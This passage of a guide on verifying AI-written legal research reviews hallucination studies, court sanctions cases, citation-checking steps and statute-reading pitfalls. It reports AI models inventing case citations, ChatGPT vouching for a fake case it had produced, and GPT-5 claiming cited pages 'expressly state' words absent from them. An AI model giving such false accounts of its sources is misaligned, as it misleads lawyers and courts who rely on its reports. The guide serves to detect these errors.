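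Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, responded to that result in a Thomson Reuters post, reporting accuracy of about 90% in internal tests. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a senior lawyer settled disagreements. He suggested that the study found lower accuracy because it included types of question that customers rarely ask. The researchers agree that they designed their questions to be hard, and they do not estimate the error rate in everyday use. But hallucination rates were only slightly higher for questions about a particular place or time than for others, and they stayed high for ordinary research questions. Dahn's post doesn't include the questions or grades, so outsiders cannot use it to check the 90% figure. Even if the figure is right, a lawyer who asks ten questions a day should expect about one inaccurate answer a day.

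### Tests of general models

Dahl and colleagues tested four general models from 2023 without giving them any documents. They drew 5,000 cases from each level of the federal courts and asked questions such as who wrote the opinion or whether the court affirmed the decision below. The models gave false answers to between 58% (ChatGPT 4) and 88% (Llama 2) of the questions the researchers could check against records. The models did worse on obscure cases than on prominent ones. When asked whether two Supreme Court decisions agreed, they were wrong about half the time, little better than guessing.

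Newer models are much better at producing real citations, though progress has not been steady. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, the same 92 requests to draft legal documents. They modeled the requests on court filings in which judges had found AI errors, then checked more than 8,000 resulting citations against Westlaw and a free database. They counted a citation as failed if no such case existed or the name belonged to a different case. The failure rate fell from around 25% for early models to 1.23% for a mid-2024 GPT-4o model, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

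The rise is probably not chance, since the researchers' statistical test found that a difference that large would occur by chance only about one time in a thousand. The GPT-4o models cited the least-known cases of all and had the lowest failure rates, so the obscurity of the cases that newer models cite doesn't seem to explain the rise. Newer models also put more citations in each document, so the checker has more to do even when the failure rate stays the same. All these percentages are minimum error rates, because a real case cited for something it never decided would count as correct.

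*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) gave 21 models a harder task. The models received legal questions based on 1,000 real court opinions and had to list, without search, the authorities that the court had cited. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.80 out of 100. The score penalizes both missing and extra citations, so a model loses points for naming a real and relevant case that the court did not cite. A score of 6.80 therefore does not mean that 93% of the model's citations were fake.

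The study's "misleading answer rate" counts only answers that scored 40 or less, not all answers. It is the share of those in which the model named a specific case instead of stating that it had no answer. The rate exceeded 94% for 20 of the 21 models, which shows that a model without search rarely warns the user when it fails. Instructions to express uncertainty reduced some of the confident inventions but did not make the citations more accurate.

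### Why the rates cannot be compared

The headline figures for ChatGPT (6.57%) and Lexis+ AI (17%) measure different things, so they do not show that ChatGPT is safer.

| Study | What it tested | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl and colleagues | Four general models of 2023, no documents | False answers to one question about a case | 58% to 88% |
| Magesh and colleagues | Three legal research tools, spring 2024 | Answers with a false statement or a misused source | 17% to 33% |
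| Liu and colleagues | Eight ChatGPT models, late 2023 to late 2025 | Citations to a missing or misnamed case | 1.23% at best, 6.57% for GPT-5.1 |
| Chen and colleagues | 21 models without search | Match with the citations in the court's opinion | 6.80 out of 100 at best |

Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if any part of it was false, while Liu and colleagues counted each citation separately. At GPT-5.1's error rate, a document with ten citations would have about an even chance of containing at least one bad citation, if the errors were independent. The two studies also define error differently. Magesh and colleagues counted the Missouri camping answer against Lexis+ AI, but Liu and colleagues would have passed the same citation in a ChatGPT draft, because the case exists and has the right name.

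The studies also differ in their questions and dates. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the 2024 test. None of the four studies tested a model released in 2026, so their figures are weak evidence about the error rate of a current system. The types of error they found are probably a better guide for a checker than the percentages, although the mix of errors may also have changed.

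### Errors that courts have caught

The best-known record of these errors outside the laboratory is Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions from around the world. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on false material from an AI system, and a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The software vendor Vaquill (2026) found 2,184 cases in the database on October 12, 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. A copy from May 2026 had 1,455 cases in total.

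These numbers do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written text, though the total is probably large. Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil suits in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026). An error enters the database only if a judge or an opponent notices it and the court mentions it in a decision that Charlotin finds. He warns that the database does not track all fake citations or all use of AI in court.

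Trends are hard to read for the same reason. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites 574 American cases from the database for the first half of 2026, more than the 526 for all of 2025. Yet Keckley's *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (2026) reports research showing that the worldwide number fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. People may be checking their filings more carefully, or judges may have stopped remarking on errors that no longer surprise them. A separate Canadian count was still growing, with 104 decisions for 2025 and 146 for January to September 2026, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026).

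Court records overrepresent errors that are easy to catch. Legal Reader cites a LawDistrict analysis of 3,609 documented errors, of which 53% were fabricated citations, 26% misrepresented a real case and 20% were false quotations. A law clerk can catch a fabricated case by searching for it and finding nothing, but has to read a real one to discover that it does not support the claim. Misrepresentations are therefore probably more common in filings than in these records. An answer like the worker's would probably not appear in the records. If her lawyer had filed a brief relying on *Goodman*, the judge would most likely have applied the four-year rule and treated the mistake as an ordinary error of law.

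## Confirming that each cited authority exists and supports the claim

Once the answer is split into propositions, the checker compares each one that has a citation with its source, in five steps that start with those requiring the least effort. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that the first two steps need only a database lookup, while the other three need the text of the decision.

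| Step | What it catches | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the volume, reporter and page | A citation that leads nowhere | It may lead to a different case |
| Match the case name, court and year | A real citation attached to the wrong case | The quotation may be invented |
| Search for the quoted words | An invented or altered quotation | The words may come from a dissent or another page |
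| Read the cited page | A wrong pincite or a missing context | The page may be on the topic without supporting the claim |
| Compare the page with the proposition | A misstated holding | A later statute or decision may have changed the law |

### Looking up the citation and matching the name

The checker types the volume, reporter and page into a database of decisions. Westlaw and Lexis charge for this, while CourtListener, run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, is free. If the citation has no volume or page, she searches for the name and year. Liu and colleagues describe a plaintiff without a lawyer who cited a nonexistent case, "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", in a federal court in Nevada.

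Finding a decision under a citation doesn't confirm that it is the case named. When Liu and colleagues tested ChatGPT's citations, they counted *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348, as a failure because that volume and page belong to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* In a Pennsylvania lawsuit in 2025, a lawyer cited a Westlaw number for *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services*, supposedly a 2019 decision of a Pennsylvania appeals court. The number belonged to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, which a federal court in New York decided a day after the supposed date of *Tinch*.

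A mismatch can also be a typing error. Liu and colleagues found more than ten such errors in briefs that lawyers wrote before chatbots were in general use. One brief cited *Vela v. City of Houston* as 216 F.3d 659, but the correct volume is 276. If the checker finds a case with the same name, court and year at a nearly identical citation, she can correct the number and continue.

### Finding the quotation

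If the answer quotes the decision, the checker searches the decision's text for the quoted words. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) reproduces an error this search would catch, taken from a real court filing. The filing cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*, 217 F.R.D. 309, for two sentences on a lawyer's duty to supervise, including "The duty to supervise is nondelegable." The case exists and the citation is correct, but the opinion doesn't contain the quotation.

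The *Zubulake* lawsuit produced several opinions on related principles, so a checker who cannot find a quotation in one of them should search the others before concluding that it is fabricated.

Searching for four or five distinctive words in a row works better than searching for the whole quotation. Lawyers put brackets around words they have changed and dots where they have left words out, and scanned opinions contain misread letters, so a search for the full passage can fail even when the quotation is accurate. The checker then compares the rest by eye. One old brief quoted a court as writing "jurisdiction over all civil proceedings" where the opinion has "of all". That slip is harmless, but replacing "may" with "must" would change the rule.

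Finding the words doesn't settle whose view they express, since the judge may have been quoting another decision that she was about to reject.

### Reading the page and judging support

The pincite identifies the page the checker needs to read. Electronic copies usually mark the printed page breaks with an asterisk and a number. If the answer gives no pincite, she has to search the whole opinion, which some judges refuse to do when a lawyer leaves the pincite out. A federal court in Ohio warned in 2024 that it would disregard case citations that lacked a pincite, according to Liu and colleagues.

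She reads enough around the cited passage to see what question the court was answering. Then she checks that the passage and the proposition concern the same people, law and conditions. A small difference can make a claim false. For example, Liu and colleagues took a brief stating that people can sue members of the U.S. Parole Commission under § 1983 when the members act under a particular statute on the District of Columbia. They changed the ending to say that the members were acting under the Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The altered sentence still cites a real case about the right officials and the right kind of lawsuit, but the case does not support it.

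Some misstatements are much larger. A lawyer in a 2025 Pennsylvania defamation case wrote that the state's Superior Court had "emphasized" in *Blackwell v. Eskin* that plaintiffs must show the precise content and origin of the statements they complain about. Liu and colleagues report that the opinion doesn't discuss the point.

A fluent paraphrase can influence how a reader understands an opinion, so it helps to write down what the court decided in one sentence before rereading the AI's version. If the passage supports only part of the claim, the reader narrows the claim or finds another source for the rest. The five steps would not catch the error in the Pennsylvania worker's answer, because the false claim had no citation.

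Statutes need similar steps. The checker looks up the title and section, compares the quoted words with the code, and reads the exact subdivision the answer cites.

### How well AI agents catch planted errors

Checking a long document this way takes hours, so Liu and colleagues tested whether AI systems could do some of the work. Their benchmark, LePhantomCite, contains 1,300 short texts. A thousand are excerpts from 245 briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, and the researchers planted errors in half of them. The other 300 are statements of a case's holding that language models wrote for an earlier study. The researchers compared each statement with Westlaw and found only 42 correct. In total, the benchmark has 4,499 citations, and 1,107 of them contain an error.

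They gave several models the tools to work as an *agent*, which takes a series of actions and uses the result of each to choose the next. The agent first lists every citation, quotation and stated holding in the excerpt. It then picks one of eight actions, such as looking up a citation on CourtListener, opening an opinion, searching its text or searching the web. After each action, it updates the list, marking each item as correct, hallucinated or still pending. It can take up to 30 steps.

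In one example, GPT-5 checked a brief that quoted two phrases from *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* and cited "130 S. Ct. at 608-09". The agent looked up page 608 and found nothing, because the database lists a case by its first page. It then found the case at 130 S. Ct. 599 and eventually confirmed both phrases in the opinion. That copy had no page numbers, so the agent could not confirm that the phrases were on the cited pages. At step 28, a web search found documents with page numbers, and the agent did not flag the citation.

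The researchers used 390 of the texts to measure recall, the share of real errors that a checker flags, and precision, the share of its flags that are real errors.

| System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search tools | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 as an agent | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% |

GPT-5 caught about five errors in six, but about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, missed more than a third of the errors, but only a quarter of its flags were false alarms. GPT-5's result is probably more useful to a person who will review every flag, because a false alarm takes a few minutes to check and a missed error may end up in court. The two systems used different models, instructions and search software, so the test doesn't show which model is the better checker. For both systems, a larger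 share of flags would be false alarms on ordinary documents, where errors are rarer than in this set.

The results by type of error are more informative than the totals.

| Planted error | How the researchers made it | GPT-5's recall | Gemini 2.5 Flash's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | Used a reporter that does not exist | 100% | 100% |
| Case name mismatch | Swapped in another real case's name or citation | 100% | 100% |
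| Incorrect pincite | Changed the page to an earlier one in the same case | 52.8% | 18.9% |
| Verbatim misquote | Replaced one or two words with synonyms | 95.2% | 78.6% |
| Content misrepresentation | Altered the holding, or used a model's false one | 83.2% | 60.3% |

The perfect scores for non-existent citations may overstate how well the agents detect invented cases. One of the planted citations was to "Cal. Rptr. 4th", a series that doesn't exist, while chatbots usually invent cases in real reporters. But the volume and page of an invented case in a real reporter often belong to another case, and GPT-5 caught every error of that kind too. An invented Westlaw number is harder to disprove without access to Westlaw.

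GPT-5 probably found more misquotes and false holdings because it spent more of its effort reading. It used 37.3% of its actions to search inside opinions it had already opened, compared with 14.9% for Qwen3-8B, the weakest agent. Qwen3-8B used almost half of its actions on citation lookups.

Many of GPT-5's misses had little to do with law. In 36.7% of them, it reached the 30-step limit before it had verified the citation. In another 30.6%, it stopped early, overlooked part of the text or returned its answer in the wrong format. In about half of the excerpts, it also repeated searches. The excerpts had a median of two citations, whereas the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000. When using an agent on a full brief, it makes sense to give it a few citations at a time and keep a separate list of those it has finished.

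### Models that already have the page

An agent can miss a wrong pincite because it never found the page or because it misjudged what it read. Verma's study separates these causes by giving the model the page. Each model received a paragraph from a court opinion or legal brief with one citation marked, and the text of the cited page. If the citation had no pincite, the model received the whole decision. It then had to determine whether the source supported the claim and explain why.

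Verma corrupted real citations in three ways. He replaced the case with an unrelated one, replaced it with another case from the same document, or changed only the page. He tested thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, one of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of fourteen configurations.

The models caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases. In court opinions, they caught 74% to 93% of the swaps within a document, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages. In briefs, they caught 52% to 83% of the wrong pages. Verma suggests that briefs may make narrower claims, so a wrong page stands out more, but he did not measure this.

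Newer and more expensive models were not always better. GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning caught fewer wrong pages than the older GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6 caught the fewest in court opinions, though it also raised the fewest false alarms. Extended reasoning raised the share of wrong pages GPT-5.4 caught in court opinions from 48.5% to 59.8%.

The test labels are imperfect because a neighboring page sometimes supports the claim as well. Verma asked three legal analysts with litigation experience to judge 23 citations from each collection. They agreed with the expected answer 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. The models' real recall may therefore be somewhat higher than measured. Though small, the sample also shows that careful people sometimes disagree about whether a page supports a claim.

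### Why a page on the right topic passes

Pages of the same opinion usually share the parties, the statute and much of the vocabulary. A model that judges a citation by similarity of subject will therefore reject an unrelated case but accept the wrong page of the correct case, which is the pattern Verma found.

One of Verma's examples is a securities case about Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. A court opinion had quoted the case for the rule that "statements must be analyzed in context", and the correct page was 364. Verma changed the page number to 371, which is about the intense competition between Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported its answer with a sentence about context that does not appear on page 371.

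For roughly two-thirds of the wrong citations it accepted, GPT-5 wrote in its explanation that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that was not there. A lawyer who read only the explanation would think the model had checked the page. The model generates its explanation by the same kind of prediction as its verdict, so the explanation is not a record of what it looked at.

GPT-5 may sometimes have relied on its memory of famous opinions. It accepted a wrong page of *SEC v. Chenery*, a 1943 Supreme Court decision, and quoted words that appear on a different page of the opinion. Its training text almost certainly included that opinion. This would explain why a model given the right document may not draw its answer from it.

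Verma then tried stricter instructions, which told the model to check that any quoted words appear on the page, to judge the page and not the whole case, and to claim that a page "expressly states" something only if it could find the words. The instructions also included an example of a wrong page from the right case. The table gives the results for six of the configurations on court opinions.

| Model | Wrong pages caught | With stricter instructions | Sound citations flagged | With stricter instructions |
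|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 77.5% | 34.9% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 68.8% | 11.6% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 73.2% | 13.1% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 51.5% | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 77.9% | 11.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 67.7% | 11.0% | 13.7% |

Every model caught more wrong pages and also flagged more sound citations. Verma concludes that the instructions made the models generally more skeptical but not more selective. That fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false alarms tripled, better than Claude Opus 4.6, whose recall rose by 15 percentage points while its false alarms rose by only one.

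For one group of errors, ordinary text search would have helped more than either set of instructions. When the paragraph quoted the case and GPT-5 wrongly accepted the page, the quoted words were missing from that page 92% of the time. A search program can detect this in a fraction of a second, and it won't accept a page just because it is on the right topic. It makes sense to check quotations with such a program, have a person review any it can't find, and use a language model for the questions that need reading.

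Both studies used planted errors. They tested only citations to court decisions, so their figures do not show how well a model can check a claim about a statute. Neither measured how many of the same errors a human checker would catch in the same time.

### When the decision is hard to get

American court opinions are in the public domain, but no single free service holds them all. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 different citations from briefs by experienced lawyers and could not find 2,854 of them, about one in ten, on CourtListener. Most of the missing citations were Westlaw or Lexis numbers. A checker who treats every failed lookup as a fabrication will therefore wrongly flag many real citations.

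The test of AI agents included 132 correct citations that were missing from CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false, GPT-5 flagged 25%, and Claude Code flagged about 11%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the citations through other sources and left another 33 undecided.

If a search by Westlaw number finds nothing, the checker can search by the parties' names or the docket number, or look for later decisions that cite the case. GPT-5 could not find *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, on CourtListener, but a web search led it to a federal court document that cited the case by that number. Such a document is good evidence that the case exists, but not that it supports the claim. A mention on an ordinary web page is much weaker evidence, because articles and court orders about AI errors repeat fake citations.

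Even a free decision may lack the official reporter's page numbers, because commercial publishers add those. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. In their summary for general readers, Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results on pincites to this lack of access, not to the models' ability. Verma's results suggest that access and ability both matter, since his models had the right text and still failed to catch many wrong page numbers.

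Paid services fill many of these gaps, but they are expensive for someone with a single case. Liu and colleagues cite a law library's figure of up to $100 for one query on a commercial service. PACER, the federal courts' system, charges by the page. A public law library may offer free access to Westlaw or Lexis on its computers, so a person without a subscription can ask there before giving up on a citation.

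This part of the check is much easier in Canada. CanLII, a free database that the country's law societies maintain through their federation, covers all Canadian jurisdictions and is generally complete for cases decided after 2001. In a 2025 decision, Ontario's human rights tribunal remarked that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Canadian decisions also have numbered paragraphs, so a pincite works in any copy. But CanLII did not allow automated agents when Liu and colleagues wrote their summary, so a person had to search it.

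The checker needs a separate label for citations she could not confirm. "Not found on CourtListener" describes a search of only one database, and anyone relying on her work should be able to distinguish it from "this volume and page belong to another case".

### Asking the chatbot to check itself

Asking the chatbot whether its citations are real is a quicker but unreliable check. One of the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* tried this in 2023, and ChatGPT answered that a fake case it had generated was real. A New York judge later sanctioned him and a colleague for filing the fake cases.

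Without a search, the chatbot has no new information the second time. It generates its reply from the same weights, and its input now includes the false citation. If the user asks for a correction, the chatbot produces the replacement in the same way, so the replacement needs all five steps too. Starting a new conversation removes the earlier text but adds no evidence.

Without search tools, GPT-5 caught 58% of the errors in LePhantomCite, and 63% of its flags were false alarms. GPT-5 had not produced those errors itself, and a model could do worse when checking citations it has just produced, because whatever led it to produce a false citation may also lead it to miss the error.

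GPT-5's improvement with tools shows that a chatbot is more useful when it can search. The user still has to open the decision, because a model can write that a page "expressly states" the rule when the page does not. It is better to ask the chatbot for a link and the exact words it relies on, then search for those words in the decision.

### What courts require

American courts make the person who files a document responsible for checking its citations. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Judge Bush (2026) wrote for the Sixth Circuit that no court filing should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified", a phrase he took from a 2025 California decision, *Noland v. Land of the Free*. The rule applies to citations from any source. LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the Sixth Circuit did not expressly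 find that AI had produced the false citations in *Whiting*.

The case began as a dispute over a fireworks show in Tennessee. The court found more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact in the briefs of two lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, not counting typing errors and sloppy citations. Some of the cases did not exist, some did not contain the quoted words, and others did not discuss the point they were cited for. The briefs also cited some real cases for legitimate propositions, but Bush rejected the idea that these made up for the fake ones. According to LawSites, the court fined each lawyer $15,000 and ordered them together to pay the other side's legal fees for the appeal and double its costs.

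Before it punished the lawyers, the court ordered them to supply a Westlaw or LexisNexis copy of every authority they cited, highlight the passages they had quoted, and explain how they had checked the citations. They replied that the order was void. The order is a good guide to what a checker should keep. A checker who saves each decision and highlights the passage that supports the claim can answer such an order quickly, and a colleague can review her work without repeating the searches.

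Lawyers who use a specialist legal tool still have a duty to check its output. In the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026), a staff member of the defendant's court-appointed lawyer used CoCounsel, a Westlaw AI tool, to draft a brief in a criminal appeal. The brief contained inaccurate quotations and misrepresented holdings, according to Reed Smith's *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs*. The lawyer admitted to the court that he had not adequately reviewed and verified the draft. The court removed him from the case and denied him payment for the appeal, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026).

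The law firm Kegler Brown compares *Farris* with *Dec v. Mullin*, which the Seventh Circuit decided four days earlier, and finds that the two courts agreed that lawyers must verify AI-generated work but disagreed on how harshly to respond when they don't. The client can also lose the case without a trial, as in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* (2026), where a federal judge in New York entered a default judgment against a client whose lawyer had kept filing false citations.

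Lawyers may also have reason to check the other side's citations. In *Noland*, the California court fined the lawyer who cited the fake cases but declined to make him pay his opponents, because they had not alerted the court to the fakes. Verma thinks this suggests that the duty to verify may come to cover an opponent's filings, though the law on this is still developing.

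## Reading a statute together with the rest of the statute book

The provision that changes the result of a correctly quoted section may be a definition elsewhere in the code, an amendment that took effect last month, or a federal statute that overrides a state one. A checker can look for it in this order:

1. Decide which date determines the law that applies.
2. Get the version of the section that was in force on that date.
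3. Read the definitions of its key words.
4. Follow its cross-references, then search for provisions that refer back to it.
5. Look for exceptions and for clauses that begin with "notwithstanding".
6. Look for later or more specific statutes, for regulations and, if the section is state law, for federal law that overrides it.

### Choosing the date

The law that applies is usually the law in force on the day of the events, even if it has since changed. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives two German examples. In the first, a landlord gives a tenant notice in February 2025, and the tenant objects by email. Before January 1, 2025, section 574b of the German Civil Code required a signed letter, but the current version accepts an email. In the second, a police officer orders a blood sample from an apparently drunk driver in March 2017 without asking a judge, although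 one is on duty. The exception that lets police order such samples themselves took effect on August 24, 2017, so the officer's order was unlawful. A model will get the tenant's case wrong if it relies on old training text, and the driver's if it prefers the newest text.

Similar mistakes are easy to make in American criminal law. In *Logan v. United States* (2007), which FindLaw reproduces, the Supreme Court said the maximum sentence for possessing a gun after a felony conviction was ordinarily 10 years. Congress raised it to 15 in June 2022. A person with a felony conviction who was caught with a gun in 2021 still faces the old maximum, because the Constitution forbids increasing the punishment for a crime after it was committed.

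Courts sometimes apply a version of a statute other than the one in force when the events happened. New rules of court procedure often apply to cases already under way, and a legislature can include a provision in the amending Act that sets when its changes start to apply. The U.S. Code usually prints such provisions in the notes below a section, under a heading such as "Effective Date", so a copy of the section alone omits them.

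A section can also contain rules that have expired. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a Vermont section on extended unemployment benefits. One paragraph requires a worker's total wages to be at least one and a half times her wages in her best quarter, but only for benefit years that began between January 1988 and March 1993. The next paragraph sets a different test for later years. Vermont's current code contains both, so an answer that quoted only the expired test would still match the official text.

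### Models prefer newer law

China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but courts still apply the older ones to many earlier events. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used this change to test how well models choose between versions of the law. They collected 51,956 judgments from 2022 to 2024, half of them citing the old statutes and half the Code. They gave nine models the facts and the plaintiff's claims from samples of these cases and compared the provisions each model chose with those the court had cited. A model earned credit only for the right provision in the right version.

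All nine models scored above 70% on the cases under the Code and below 25% on the cases under older law. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of the errors came from applying the Code where an older statute governed. The models could recognize the older law but often failed to apply it to a set of facts. They correctly identified which version a provision came from 88% to 100% of the time, and they scored above 80% on abstract questions about when the Code applies.

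Extra reasoning did not reliably help. Claude Opus 4.6 scored under 3% on the older cases at every effort setting. A hint about the timing rules helped more, raising GPT-5.4's score at high effort from 24% to 42% and Claude Opus 4.6's to between 10% and 13%. So it is worth giving the model the date of the events and asking which version of the law applied then, but the checker still has to confirm the answer.

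Web search can make the problem worse. Prior and colleagues asked five models 312 questions about amended German provisions. Web search helped inconsistently, and on questions about past events the models were strongly biased toward current law, probably in part because web pages mostly describe current law. The models improved substantially when the researchers first extracted the date of the events and removed every version of a provision that was not in force on that date.

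### Getting the text that was in force

A checker needs to know when a version of a statute took effect and whether it was still in force on the date in question. *LexKairos* (2026), another benchmark of legal timing, tests these two points separately, among others. People usually look up federal law in the United States Code, but the printed Code is not always the final text.

Under 1 U.S.C. § 204, the U.S. Code is "legal evidence" of the law only for the titles that Congress has enacted as law. About half the titles have been enacted, including Title 18, on crimes. The others, including Title 42, which contains § 1981, are prima facie evidence, which means that courts accept them until someone shows that they differ from the Acts Congress passed. The government prints those Acts in the *Statutes at Large*.

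The Code rarely differs from the Acts Congress passed, but one difference lasted for decades. In 1916 Congress allowed national banks in places with up to 5,000 inhabitants to sell insurance. The 1952 edition of the Code omitted the provision, with a note that Congress had repealed it in 1918. In *United States National Bank of Oregon v. Independent Insurance Agents of America* (1993), the Supreme Court read the Acts, concluded that someone had misplaced the quotation marks in the 1918 Act, and held that the provision was still in force. A checker who searched only the Code would have wrongly concluded that the banks had no such power.

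Past versions of British statutes are easier to find. On legislation.gov.uk, run by the National Archives, a reader can open many Acts as they stood on a chosen day and see each change on a timeline. The site's editors need time to add new amendments to the text, so a notice with the provision lists the changes they have not yet applied. A checker who skips the notice can copy the text exactly and still have superseded wording. Germany has no official machine-readable collection of past versions, so Prior and colleagues had to use buzer.de, a private site.

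If no dated version is available, someone has to merge the amendments into the old text, and language models do this badly. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites an experiment in which the merged text was exactly right for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments.

### A worked example: a conviction and a gun

Suppose a Colorado court convicted a man in 2019 of a misdemeanor that carried up to 18 months in jail, and the judge gave him probation. He asks an AI system whether he can own a gun under federal law. The system answers no, citing 18 U.S.C. § 922(g)(1), which bars gun possession by anyone convicted of "a crime punishable by imprisonment for a term exceeding one year". The answer seems to follow, because the maximum sentence for his offense was more than a year.

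The claim is wrong because 18 U.S.C. § 921(a)(20) defines the quoted phrase to exclude any state offense that the state classifies as a misdemeanor and makes punishable by two years or less in prison. Section 922(g)(1) does not refer to this definition, so a reader has to know to look for one. The Justice Department's petition in *United States v. Ingram* quotes the two provisions one after the other, and a checker should read them together in the same way.

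| State conviction | Maximum sentence | Does § 922(g)(1) apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanor | 1 year | No, because the maximum does not exceed one year |
| Misdemeanor | 18 months | No, because of the exception |
| Misdemeanor | 2 years | No, because the exception covers "two years or less" |
| Misdemeanor | 2½ years | Yes |
| Felony | 18 months | Yes, because the exception covers only misdemeanors |

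The word "punishable" in the two sections also needs care. The Ninth Circuit (2008) explained in *United States v. Carr* that it refers to the statutory maximum, not the sentence the person received, so the man's probation makes no difference. Probation would not help someone convicted of one of Pennsylvania's most serious misdemeanors either, because those carry up to five years.

The maximum may have changed since the conviction. Colorado lowered its maximum misdemeanor sentence to 364 days in 2022. In *McNeill v. United States* (2011), which concerned a related sentencing law, the Supreme Court used the maximum that applied when the state court convicted the defendant, not a later one. So a checker may need to look up the state maximum as of the day of the conviction and the federal rule as of the day of the gun possession.

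Classifying the offense can also be hard. New Jersey's criminal code divides offenses into "crimes" of four degrees and lesser "disorderly persons offenses", and a fourth-degree crime carries up to 18 months in prison. The federal definition alone does not settle whether such a crime counts as a misdemeanor, so the checker would have to look for court decisions on that question. Section 921(a)(20) also excludes some business offenses, such as antitrust violations, and, generally, convictions that a state has expunged or pardoned.

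Next the checker looks for other provisions that could bar the man. Paragraph (g)(9) of § 922 covers anyone convicted of a "misdemeanor crime of domestic violence", which § 921(a)(33) defines separately. ATF, which enforces federal gun laws, notes that this definition includes misdemeanors under federal, state and tribal law. If the man was convicted of assaulting his wife, (g)(9) would bar him despite the two-year exception.

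State law may give a different answer. California bars people convicted of certain misdemeanors from having guns for ten years. Under 18 U.S.C. § 927, the federal gun statute overrides state laws like this one only if the two directly conflict. Federal law may also bar someone from having a gun when state law allows it. In *United States v. Nazzaro*, federal prosecutors charged a defendant who held a valid Massachusetts card authorizing him to keep his guns at home. Massachusetts allows up to two and a half years for some misdemeanors, which puts them outside the federal exception.

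The corrected answer is that § 922(g)(1) does not bar the man, but he still has to check the other paragraphs of § 922(g) and the law of the state where he lives.

A model given the missing definition may still misapply it. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra on questions about contracts, which also define their own terms. Adding the definition corrected more answers than it spoiled, but about half of the original errors remained. The model's confidence and other signals it produced were poor indicators that a definition was missing. A checker should therefore look up each key term even if the model seems confident.

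### When two statutes conflict

Legislatures often state which of two provisions prevails. For example, the four-year rule in section 1658(a) gives way to other laws, and section 1658(b), on securities fraud, begins "Notwithstanding subsection (a)", so its time limits prevail over that rule. A checker should search for wording like this before reasoning about which statute should prevail. It can appear far from the provision it limits, so the checker should also search the code for that provision's section number.

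If two statutes conflict and the legislature has not said which prevails, courts use two old rules. A later statute prevails over an earlier one, and a specific statute prevails over a general one. These rules give opposite results when the later statute is the general one. Courts also presume that a legislature does not repeal a statute without making that clear, so they try to give effect to both statutes.

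*Morton v. Mancari* (1974) shows how these rules interact. A 1934 statute gave Native Americans preference for jobs at the federal Bureau of Indian Affairs, and a 1972 statute forbade racial discrimination in most federal employment. Other employees of the Bureau argued that the later statute had ended the preference, and a trial court agreed. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. The preference was the more specific law, and Congress had created new preferences of the same kind three months after passing the 1972 statute, which it probably would not have done if it had just abolished such preferences.

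In *Epic Systems Corp. v. Lewis* (2018), the Supreme Court divided five to four over whether two federal statutes conflicted. Employees had signed contracts that sent disputes to individual arbitration, a private procedure used in place of a court. A 1925 statute tells courts to enforce arbitration agreements. The employees relied on a 1935 statute that protects workers who act together, which they said included suing as a group. The majority found no conflict because it read the 1935 statute as covering union organizing and similar activity, and it required anyone claiming that one statute displaces another to show that Congress clearly intended this. The four dissenters read the 1935 statute more broadly and said that if the two did conflict, the 1935 statute should prevail because it was later and more specific.

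The rules for reading statutes together did not decide *Epic Systems*, because the justices first had to agree on what each statute covered. If an AI system writes that "the more specific statute controls", the checker should treat that as an argument and look for a decision about the same two statutes. If there is none, she should mark the point as unsettled.

### Regulations and federal preemption

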